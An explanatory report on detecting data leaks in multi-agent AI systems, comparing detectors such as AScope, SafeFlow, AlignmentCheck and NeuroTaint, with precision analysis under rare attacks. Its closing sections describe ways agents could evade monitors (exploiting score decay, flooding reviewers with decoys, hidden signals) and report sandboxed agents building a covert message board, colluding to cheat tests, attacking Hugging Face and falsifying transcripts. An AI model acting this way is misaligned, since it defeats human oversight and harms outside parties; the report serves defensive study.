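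The answer affects what the company should fix. If Outreach was an unwitting relay, replacing it would help little, because the new agent would probably act on the same message in the same way. The company would do better to keep complaints out of the notes file and check recipients before sending. If Outreach sends the list even after learning that the recipient is unauthorised, the company also needs to change Outreach's instructions or model.

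## How accurate are path detectors in controlled tests?

Researchers have published detailed test results for two systems that follow data through a graph of agents. AScope reads logs and raises alerts, while SafeFlow runs alongside the agents and can block an action before it takes effect. Both caught most of the attacks in their tests. But attacks were far more common in the tests than they would be at a real company, and if attacks were rare, AScope's real alerts would be hard to find among its false alarms.

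### How AScope scores a chain of events

Cai and colleagues built AScope on their graph of events. Wei, Shen and colleagues, in *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, described an early version called MAScope, with one case study and no accuracy figures. AScope works in five steps:

1. It collects messages and tool calls from the agents' logs, and process, file and network events from the operating system, and matches them by time.
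2. A language model picks out sensitive items in the text, such as passwords, phone numbers and shell commands, and sorts them into fixed categories.
3. AScope gives each event a weight, which depends on the items involved, the type of operation and whether the destination is trusted.
4. It connects the events into trajectories, which are chains of events that each lead up to one node, and gives each trajectory a score.
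5. A language model called the Supervisor judges the highest-scoring trajectories. It checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data went to an untrusted destination and whether anyone gained privileges without authorisation.

The weights come from samples that the researchers rated by hand. A password has a risk of 0.96 and contact details 0.68. AScope multiplies the risk by 0.31 for a message between agents and by 0.79 for reading or writing a file. One phone number therefore adds about 0.21 to the weight of a message and 0.54 to that of a file write, before any extra for warning signs such as an external destination. Forty phone numbers add forty times as much, so the stolen customer list would rank well above Priya's single invoice.

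The score of a trajectory H with m events is

Score(H) = Σ γ^(tₘ − tᵢ) × w(eᵢ)

Here w(eᵢ) is the weight of event i, tᵢ is its time and tₘ is the time of the last event. γ is above 0 and at most 1, so older events usually count less. Cai and colleagues don't give the value of γ or the unit of time.

Suppose γ is 0.9 per minute. When Outreach sends its email at 09:06, the database read at 09:00 keeps 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its weight. If Outreach waited until 10:00, the read would keep 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. The email itself always keeps its full weight, so a late email full of phone numbers could still score highly. But if Report had reworded the list so that step 2 missed the numbers, the earlier events would be the main evidence, and after an hour they would have almost no weight. The Supervisor might then never see the trajectory. Setting γ to 1 would remove the decay, but long harmless trajectories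 would then score highly just because they contain many events. The labels in the path check don't decay, so they avoid this trade-off.

Step 2 also misses many sensitive items. With Gemini-3.6 Flash, it found 54.4% of them, and 72.5% of the items it picked out were correct. Without the fixed categories, the same model found 72.1% of the sensitive items, but only 42.6% of the items it picked out were correct.

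Recall also depends heavily on the cut-off for what counts as sensitive. The Supervisor's rule about untrusted destinations applies only to items that score at least 0.7, so a phone number, which starts at 0.68, qualifies only if a warning sign raises its score. On the data that the researchers used to choose the cut-off, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced recall from 100% to 42%.

### Ten staged attacks

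Cai and colleagues staged ten attacks on teams of agents in five applications, with about 2,000 log entries per attack. In one, a document with hidden instructions made a planning agent tell a second agent to read staff records and a third to email them outside. The researchers marked by hand which paths and nodes belonged to each attack and compared them with AScope's output:

| | In the attacks | Found | Wrongly reported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
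|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 23 | 13 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| Nodes | 72 | 55 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |

With P for precision and R for recall, the formula for F1 is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It stays closer to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case. (The counts for the separate attacks add up to four wrongly reported paths, not three. With four, the F1 for paths would be 65.0%.)

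Paths are harder to identify than nodes because AScope has to recover the whole route. When several routes share nodes, it may merge them into one, and the others then count as missed. It found at least one correct path in every attack, which may be enough to alert an analyst but not to block every route. For example, if it reported only the route through Outreach, the four-agent company might leave the route through Calendar's invitations open.

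The graph seems to help a great deal. When the researchers gave the same language model the raw logs without a graph, node F1 fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. Some of that drop may come from the length of the input, since the model had to search about 2,000 log entries instead of reading a few short trajectories. Without the step that extracts sensitive items, F1 fell to 62.0%, and without the Supervisor's analysis, it fell to 78.3%.

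The comparison with other detectors is less informative. *G-Safeguard* scored only 9.5%, but its developers built it for a different task, finding compromised agents in a graph of their messages. The correct answers in AScope's test also include processes, files and network addresses, which G-Safeguard cannot represent. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well G-Safeguard finds compromised agents.

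All ten scenarios contained an attack, so the test couldn't measure how often AScope raises an alert when there is no attack. AScope took 52 to 197 seconds per scenario, depending on the language model. Building the graph took less than 20 milliseconds, and the language models took nearly all the rest. At that speed, AScope is better suited to reviewing logs than to holding an email until the check finishes.

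### AScope and AlignmentCheck on the same traces

Cai and colleagues also tested AScope on traces (records of single runs) from AgentDojo. They compared it with AlignmentCheck, which Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). AlignmentCheck, which doesn't build a graph, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and asks it whether the agent has started pursuing some other goal.

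Both detectors used GPT-5.6 Sol and received the same evidence. Each processed 645 traces, of which 288 contained a successful attack. Both caught 284 of those, for a recall of 98.6%, but AScope raised more than twice as many false alarms:

| AgentDojo setting | Traces | Successful attacks | AScope: false-positive rate | AlignmentCheck: false-positive rate | AScope: precision | AlignmentCheck: precision |
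|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 160 | 90 | 20.0% | 7.1% | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Slack | 126 | 97 | 62.1% | 6.9% | 84.3% | 98.0% |
| Travel | 159 | 15 | 19.4% | 6.9% | 30.0% | 54.5% |
| Workspace | 200 | 86 | 18.4% | 15.8% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| All | 645 | 288 | 22.7% | 9.8% | 77.8% | 89.0% |

The two detectors disagreed on 46 traces. In all 46, the attack had failed and only AScope raised an alert.

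AScope could not use its main advantage in this test because AgentDojo has no operating-system records. Without them, AScope could not check whether a suspicious instruction had led the agent to read a file or open a connection. AgentDojo also had no messages between agents to follow. Still, the result suggests that arranging the agent's own log as a graph adds little by itself. AScope's strong score on the staged attacks probably depended on combining that log with operating-system records.

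AgentDojo's labels can also be wrong. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that a programming error makes one of its banking checks count any transfer to the attacker as a successful attack, whatever the subject line. This probably matters little here, because sending money to an attacker is harmful in any case.

### When attacks are rare

Precision depends on how common attacks are. AScope's false-positive rate was almost the same in Travel as in Banking, but its precision was 30.0% in Travel and 86.4% in Banking. Fewer than a tenth of the Travel traces contained a successful attack, so most of the alerts there were false alarms.

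In a real company, attacks should be much rarer. Suppose the company records 100,000 traces and 1 in 1,000 is compromised. With a recall of 98.6%, AScope would catch about 99 of the 100 compromised traces. With a false-positive rate of 22.7%, it would also flag about 22,700 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

In general, if a share π of traces is compromised, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

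precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Applying this formula to both detectors gives:

| Share of traces compromised | AScope: alerts that are correct | AlignmentCheck: alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 44.7% (as in the test) | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 32.6% | 52.8% |
| 1% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

If the company recorded 1,000 traces a day, AScope would raise about 227 false alarms for each real attack. An analyst who spent five minutes on each false alarm would need almost 19 hours to check them.

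If 1 trace in 1,000 is compromised, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alerts to be correct. The AgentDojo test was too small to confirm such a rate. It had 357 traces without a successful attack, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.8%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such traces with no false alarms.

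These calculations assume that the company's harmless traces resemble those in the test, which may not be true. Every AgentDojo trace in the comparison came from a run under attack, so the "harmless" ones contained failed attacks. An analyst might want alerts about some of those. Traces without attacks could produce fewer false alarms, but Cai and colleagues didn't test AScope on any. Even if its false-positive rate halved on such traces, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct.

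Evidence from other detectors is mixed. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained a simple statistical detector. It flagged 11.8% of clean traces, 21.8% of failed attacks and 38.7% of harmless traces that were especially hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of all traces were compromised, 11.7% of flagged traces would be compromised if all the harmless traces were clean, but 3.9% would be if they were all hard cases.

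AlignmentCheck may also be unreliable on clean traces. In its developers' AgentDojo test, with Llama 4 Maverick as the model, it lowered the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. The developers counted a successful run without an attack as lost if AlignmentCheck flagged it, so the drop implies that it flagged about 9.7% of such runs. Abbasi and colleagues ran its released prompt with Llama 3.3 70B and calculated that, if 2% of traces were compromised, only 9.6% of its alerts on AgentDojo would be correct.

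Detectors that follow data can also flag ordinary file work. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that tracks where data came from. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, the defence refused at least one action. Of the eight refusals, five were for legitimately reusing a file's content, two occurred because the defence confused files with the same name, and one was correct under a rule the researchers had set.

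Few published tests show how a detector's precision falls as attacks become rarer. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) does adjust precision for the failure rate when evaluating a detector of failed runs. With a recall of 63.2% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector's precision would be 25% if 1 run in 20 failed and 6% if 1 in 100 did.

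### How SafeFlow blocks an action

*SafeFlow* presents a system that blocks actions instead of reporting them afterwards. The system builds a "tainted collaboration graph" whose nodes are tasks, messages, tool calls and agent states. The edges show which node passed work or data to which. "Taints" are labels that travel along the edges, as in the path check.

The standard version of SafeFlow has seven labels. Two mark sources (sensitive data and credentials), four mark sinks (sending data outside, running code, using special privileges and destroying data), and one marks attempts to override instructions. A language model labels the user's request and fills in missing context at each node. Fixed rules then copy the labels along the graph and decide which actions to block. SafeFlow holds irreversible actions until it has processed the whole workflow, because a leak may become visible only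 at the last step.

In the quarterly summary example, SafeFlow would hold Outreach's email and then block it, because the email would send sensitive data outside the company.

It is less clear whether SafeFlow would block Priya's invoice. Under the main release rule, SafeFlow would let it through, because the task needs the email and Priya is an authorised recipient. A more detailed version of the rule also blocks any email that completes a forbidden path. A path from sensitive data to an outside address is forbidden, so this version would block the invoice too.

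The researchers tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful cases, 110 from each of four benchmarks. These cover prompt injection, harmful requests to agents with tools, risky code, and misuse of agents that browse the web. Here are the averages over the four benchmarks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| AutoDefense | 45.7% | 80.5% | 16.7% |
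| AegisLLM | 30.0% | 85.9% | 10.5% |
| GuardAgent | 27.5% | 86.5% | 9.9% |
| SafeFlow | 12.7% | 90.6% | 5.9% |

SafeFlow stopped the most attacks and cost the least useful work of the four defences, completing about 4.5 percentage points fewer harmless tasks than the undefended system. A false-positive rate of 5.9% still means about 59 false positives in every 1,000 harmless workflows. (The rate of 1.4% without any defence is odd, but it may count tasks that the agents themselves refused.)

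More labels stopped more attacks but produced more false positives. When the number of labels increased from four to 14, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 22.1% to 8.9%, and the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.4%.

On the harmful workflows, SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 language model calls and 8.8 seconds. That delay seems acceptable for an email, but it could be a problem for an agent that performs hundreds of small actions an hour. The workflows were small, with 3 to 10 nodes.

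### Was the comparison with other defences fair?

All the defences ran in the same system on the same cases, but GuardAgent, AutoDefense and AegisLLM used only the prompt and the action about to happen. SafeFlow also used the messages between agents, the earlier tool calls and the graph that connected them.

The comparison is fair for a company choosing between the defences as published, because a product that uses the available records deserves credit over one that ignores them. But it can't show whether SafeFlow's graph and rules use those records better than another method would. To find out, the researchers would have to give GuardAgent the full history as text and rerun the test.

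Most of SafeFlow's lead over GuardAgent seems to come from the extra records. When the language model that fills in context could use only information from the node itself, 25.4% of attacks succeeded, close to GuardAgent's 27.5%. When it could use everything upstream, 12.4% succeeded.

A second result, however, suggests that a good part of SafeFlow's lead may come from holding irreversible actions and applying strict rules to them, rather than from its extra records. The researchers separated cases where one local view was enough to recognise the danger from cases where the danger appeared only in several agents' combined actions. If the extra records explained the lead, it should be much larger in the second group. But averaged over the benchmarks, the attack success rate was about 14 percentage points lower with SafeFlow than with GuardAgent in the first group and about 16 points lower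 in the second.

This breakdown needs some caution because AegisLLM's figures in it don't fit the main results. On every benchmark, its attack success rate is higher in both groups than overall. That is possible only if attacks succeeded much less often in a third group of ambiguous cases, for which the researchers give no results.

### Long deployments and attackers who adapt

Staged scenarios are short, and their designers know where the attack is. A company would run a detector for months on millions of events, most of them unrelated to any attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives some idea of the difference. It applied several general-purpose detectors to 11 days of operating-system records from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The records covered 41.35 million events on one computer, with three attacks and no AI agents.

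A detector that passes risk scores along a graph found all three attacks, 140 seconds after their first event. It also raised 109 false alarms a day, which the researchers considered too many for a realistic team of analysts. That is about one false alarm per 35,000 events, and would add up to roughly 870 over the eight days after the warm-up period. The detectors with the fewest false alarms, 12 to 20 a day, found no attacks.

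A company's agents also change over time. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of tools from their simple detector to imitate a company that keeps adding new ones. Its false-positive rate rose from 19.2% when it recognised all the tools to 65.7% when it recognised none. Detectors they trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another. AlignmentCheck, which needs no such training, still worked on both. AScope and SafeFlow also rely on general language models and written rules, so they may cope better with change than a trained detector, but neither has a published test over a long deployment. AScope's developers chose its weights and cut-off using records from the same collection as the test scenarios, although they kept the scenarios themselves separate.

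Attackers will also adapt. SafeFlow tests three ways of hiding an attack from its own system: disguising sensitive data, splitting the work among more agents, and obscuring which tool or destination was involved. These raised attack success from 12.7% to between 20.9% and 24.5%. A common method of disguising harmful requests to language models raised it to 32.3%. All of these variations were prepared in advance, whereas a determined attacker could keep trying until something worked.

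Such an attacker might not need much ingenuity. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text containing each planted instruction, and their simple detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% because it had learned to treat short tool results as a sign of an attack. They didn't check whether the longer text would still have fooled the agents. Only one of the eleven evaluations they examined included attackers who adapted to the detector.

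Agents may also behave differently if they know they are being watched. In the tests of AScope and SafeFlow, the harmful aim came from a request or a planted instruction, and none of the agents had learned how the detector worked. An agent that knew about AScope's decay could copy the customer list into notes and leave it there for a day. One that knew the Supervisor sees only the highest-scoring trajectories could produce many harmless but suspicious-looking ones, so that the real leak ranked below them. A company could test for this by telling the people who design its trial attacks exactly how the detector works and running some of those attacks over several weeks.

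## Which transfers does the graph miss?

A path check follows only recorded and labelled transfers, and it can miss four kinds of transfer even when the logs are complete. An agent may rewrite data or keep it in memory until a later session. A refused request may reveal a fact. Several harmless facts may become sensitive when combined. Agents may also use an unlisted channel.

### Rewritten text and stored memories

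Suppose Report replaces the customer list with one sentence saying that most complaints come from a restaurant owner in Leeds who is about to go bankrupt. The sentence contains no name or phone number, so a filter that searches for protected values, such as RECONS, would probably let it through. The path check would flag the email whatever its wording, but it would also flag a harmless email about parking. To tell the two apart, a detector has to determine whether an email conveys information from the customer data.

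Systems such as SEAgent and Muruaga's gateway miss a transfer when one agent saves data to memory and another retrieves it in a later session.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to solve both problems. It analyses finished logs, so it can detect a leak but can't prevent one. While the agents run, NeuroTaint labels data when a tool returns it, and stores the label beside the text when an agent saves that text to memory. When a later session retrieves the text, the label comes back with it.

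For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint takes every source whose label could have reached the call and looks for evidence that its content really did:

1. It searches the call for a random code that it added to the source's text.
2. It measures how much of the source's wording survives in the call, in the same order. An overlap of 15% is usually enough.
3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists.
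4. It repeats this comparison with small pieces of the source, because one planted sentence hardly changes the meaning of a long web page.
5. If it still has no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral.

The last step looks for influence that leaves no content behind. A false complaint might say that the company's usual supplier has closed, which leads Outreach to email a different approved supplier that the complaint never mentions. (The paper's own main example is less pure. A planted search result tells an agent to send its findings to a certain web address, and the same address then appears in the agent's call, where a plain text search could find it.)

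This step can miss transfers when two sources hold the same information, because NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time. If the false complaint is in both the customer database and the notes file, removing either copy leaves the other, so the language model could correctly answer both times that Outreach would have sent the email anyway.

The researchers compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that enforces rules on labelled data while an agent runs. FIDES treats a route from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, without checking what travelled along it. For the comparison they built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios spread over 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios the source affects the sink, and in the other half it doesn't:

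| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source affects sink: copied wording | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Source affects sink: reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Source affects sink: small fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Source affects sink: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source affects sink: influence on the decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Source affects sink: other cases | 13 | 12 | 4 |
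| No effect: ordinary cases | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No effect: both texts on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No effect: the model could have known the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Overall, NeuroTaint had 92.1% precision and 93.5% recall, compared with 50.5% and 54.0% for FIDES. The result across sessions is the most convincing because it has a simple explanation: FIDES loses its labels when a session ends.

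The low number of false alarms is less convincing. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the two texts merely shared a topic. This would be normal in the four-agent company, where every agent writes about the same customers and suppliers. If a fifth of the company's harmless emails were like this, NeuroTaint would flag about 21% of all harmless emails, compared with 8% in the test. The paper also says that "safe-control policies" required a similarity of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If this means that the harmless scenarios got the stricter threshold, the test relied on knowing in advance which scenarios were harmless, and no company could know that about its emails.

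FIDES may also have done worse than it should. It flagged nothing in the 80 scenarios from four of the frameworks, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the other 16 frameworks, its recall was 67.5%. FIDES and NeuroTaint scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, so NeuroTaint's lead depends on a benchmark that its developers wrote.

A second check can remove many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 alerts and decided which actions were unsafe, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the 187 correct ones. The audit itself averaged a quarter of a second per run.

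To use this method, a company would have to keep the full text of what each agent read and wrote, and the context behind each decision. It would also have to store labels with every memory, where agents can't remove them.

### What a refusal gives away

A graph that includes only successful reads misses information revealed by a refusal. Suppose the customer database refuses to show Records the file of a customer called Ben, and its reply includes the reason, which is that Ben is in a legal dispute with the company. Records writes this in notes, Report passes it on, and Outreach mentions it in an email to a supplier. Because the database never returned Ben's file, the graph has no edge from the database to Records, and the email passes. Even a refusal without a reason could have revealed that Ben is a customer.

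*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes this kind of leak and a system, ARM, meant to stop it. ARM checks every tool call before it runs. Its graph has nodes for calls, the data they return, single fields in that data, and refused calls. After a refusal, ARM adds an edge from the refused call to the agent's next call, because the refusal may have influenced what the agent did next. It then blocks any call that such an edge leads to.

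The rule is crude, as Chinaei acknowledges, because no outside system can detect whether the refusal affected the model. The rule can block a harmless call that comes next, and it can miss an agent that waits a few steps before using what it learned.

ARM blocks the call that follows a refusal. Read literally, the published algorithm counts that block as a new refusal, so ARM would block every later call too, and a single refused request would stop the agent for the rest of the session. The software may avoid this, but the published test of a refusal couldn't have revealed the problem because the scenario ends with the second call.

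ARM blocked the attack in all three of the hand-built scenarios Chinaei tested. A simple baseline that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed all three attacks. Only one scenario involved a refusal. The other two tested whether ARM could follow data through an intermediate tool and tell a trusted field from an untrusted one. No language model took part, each scenario had a single agent, and Chinaei didn't measure false alarms. The tests show that a graph can represent the influence of a refusal, but not how well the rule would work in practice.

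With several agents, it may be simpler to treat a refusal as data. The company would record an edge from the database to Records whenever the database answers, even if it refuses, and label the refusal. The label would then pass through notes and Report to Outreach like any other. The database could also give the same answer, such as "no record available", for restricted customers and for people who aren't customers.

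The path check also produces refusals. If the mail tool rejects one version of an email and accepts another, Outreach learns something about which data the company considers sensitive. After enough attempts, an agent could work out the rules. Chinaei cites an experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred that a hidden monitor existed just from having their actions blocked.

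### Harmless pieces

Sometimes the graph has every edge but no label that would trigger an alert. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match those numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Each agent answers a question that seems harmless, but someone who combines the answers can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring his own heart.

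The researchers built 119 scenarios in which no agent held enough information to answer the final question alone. Some combinations of the agents' information revealed something sensitive, while others were harmless and useful. An attacking agent, always running Qwen3-32B, questioned the other agents one at a time. It started with a correct plan of what to ask, so the results come close to a worst case.

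They then compared several ways for the agents to decide whether to answer. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed to learn the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer:

| How the agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
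| Also use a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimate what the questioner already knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent votes several times, and any "no" blocks the answer | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| All agents share their histories and vote, and any "no" blocks the answer | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

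With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen failed to give the right answer in 31.1% of the harmless scenarios, and the attacker failed in the same share of the sensitive ones. For Gemini, both rates were 34.1%. So these agents probably weren't protecting anything, since the attacker failed no more often than any other questioner.

Patil and colleagues favour the shared vote, which gave the best average of the two numbers for Qwen and Gemini. With GPT-5, the list and the past questions scored slightly higher, at 78.0% against 77.2%. A capable model may therefore need good records more than a shared vote. But every method except the first gave the agents a list of sensitive combinations, which a company would have to write itself.

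The path check can represent such combinations if the company gives names, purchases and claims separate labels. Under Denning's rule, anyone who receives all three gets the union of the labels, and the company can forbid that union. But the procedure described earlier never updates the outside world's label. If Outreach emails a supplier a list of customer numbers and purchases on Monday, and Calendar sends an invitation on Tuesday that matches the same numbers to names, both messages could pass the check.

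To catch this, the company would have to keep a running record of everything its agents have sent to each outside address. Even that record would leave out what the supplier learned elsewhere, and the company may not know that two addresses belong to the same person.

### A message board in a package cache

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents. Each worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents behaved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI.

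Many of the agents had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They could all install software packages from the same internal repository, which didn't keep its users' activity separate, so they noticed traces of one another there. On July 8, one agent began leaving messages in the repository's cache, which it could do with only the permission to install packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to find out how the test would score them.

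Agents also divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed its assignments on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that started with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task because the results might help the other agents.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In a shorter summary, OpenAI adds that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

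The cache played the same part as the notes file in the four-agent company, except that nobody had listed it as a place where agents could write. At least three kinds of record could have shown the missing edges:

- **The repository's own log.** If every agent had its own account and the log named the author and readers of each entry, an edge would run from the writer to the cache and from the cache to each reader.
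- **The agents' transcripts.** METR read about 1,300 of them, including the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board.
- **Network connections from the sandboxes.** An agent in an isolated test shouldn't reach an outside company at all, so any such connection deserves an alert, whatever label the agent carries.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. METR found only small tests of this trick, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. A graph built from such a transcript would contain a false edge and lack a real one, which is a strong reason to compare transcripts with records that agents can't alter. METR also didn't see everything the agents did, because they used other boards and its data missed a small part of their activity.

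A path check that looks only for confidential data would have been of limited use even with a complete graph, because for the first few days the messages were mostly about the agents' tasks and ways to cheat. The check would have needed other sources, such as passwords and login details, and a rule that treated any message between these agents as a violation.

### Could the settings have predicted it?

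A permission check could have predicted the message board, but only if its influence graph described the repository correctly. If a reviewer had assumed that installing a package only reads from the repository, the graph would have had no arrows between agents. In fact, each of the 1,200 agents could write something that the others could read, which gives 1,200 × 1,199, or about 1.4 million, arrows. A test before the evaluation could have settled the question by having one agent try to leave a message in the cache and a second agent try to find it.

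OpenAI also had earlier evidence. According to METR, OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team saw models reaching the internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. An influence graph should therefore include channels that agents have already used, even if the settings suggest those channels don't exist.

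Predicting the attack from the permissions would have been much harder. As far as METR's account shows, the agents started with much the same permissions, each for its own sandbox and task. Combining these permissions would have added little, so the group would have looked about as safe as a single agent. The agents mostly gave one another information, extra labour and a willingness to take risks for the group, none of which appears in a list of permissions.

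The group's permissions grew later, on July 10, when an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them to the board, where any reader could get them. A closure rule could express this by stating that if one agent obtains a password and can write to the board, every reader of the board obtains it too. But the check would have had to run again after each new post, and by then it would have needed the board's contents as well as the settings.

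### What complete tracking would cost

Closing these gaps means keeping labels in memory, attaching them to refusals and passing them through every shared cache. More agents will then carry labels, and the system will restrict more of their work.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures this lost work in a simulation. It assumes that the system misses nothing, so the results don't cover missed leaks. The simulated agents remember everything, labels never go down, and no language model is involved. Each task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. If an agent needs results that another agent has, they travel by the shortest available route, and every agent along the way picks up their label.

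The researchers define the loss as

loss = sensitive calls / all calls

A call counts as sensitive if it introduces a sensitive label or if the agent making it already has one. The share of sensitive calls is the share of work that a strict policy might block, though it would not necessarily block all of it. For a fair comparison, the loss was also calculated for an ideal network, where the only connections are direct ones between agents that need each other's results.

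In tasks with 20 calls, 4 of which introduced sensitive data, the loss was about 5 percentage points above the ideal when all messages went through a central agent, about 4 points above in a hierarchy, and about 3 in a ring. It matched the ideal when every agent could message every other. Across nine networks, those with a larger share of the possible connections almost always had a smaller loss (a rank correlation of −0.96, where −1 would be perfect). Nine networks is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because data sent over a direct connection doesn't pass through agents that have no use for it.

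The company's notes file has the same disadvantage as a central agent. Calendar got the label C at 09:04 because it opened a file that Records had written for Report. If Records had sent the customer data to Report directly, Calendar could have read the meeting times in notes and stayed free to send invitations.

Direct connections also give the company more to monitor. Five agents that can all message one another have 10 connections, while 20 agents have 190. In the simulation, spreading the same task over more agents reduced the loss but added connections. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the loss, without adding connections. Neither change eliminated the loss, since even the ideal network had some loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need safe ways to lower labels.

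Better tools could fix many of the gaps that lead to missed transfers. A company could keep labels in memory, record refusals, track what each recipient has received, or give a package cache its own node. Dependency explosion is a more basic limit. A system can either assume that every input mattered and accept the lost work, or estimate each input's influence, as NeuroTaint does, and miss some flows. The company's logs also can't show what a recipient already knows.

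Agents could also hide signals in choices that look innocent, such as the wording, order or timing of messages, and no monitor can rule out every code they might use. The company can still limit the information each agent receives. If Records copies only the quarterly totals into notes, Outreach can't pass on a customer's phone number in any code, because it never had the number.
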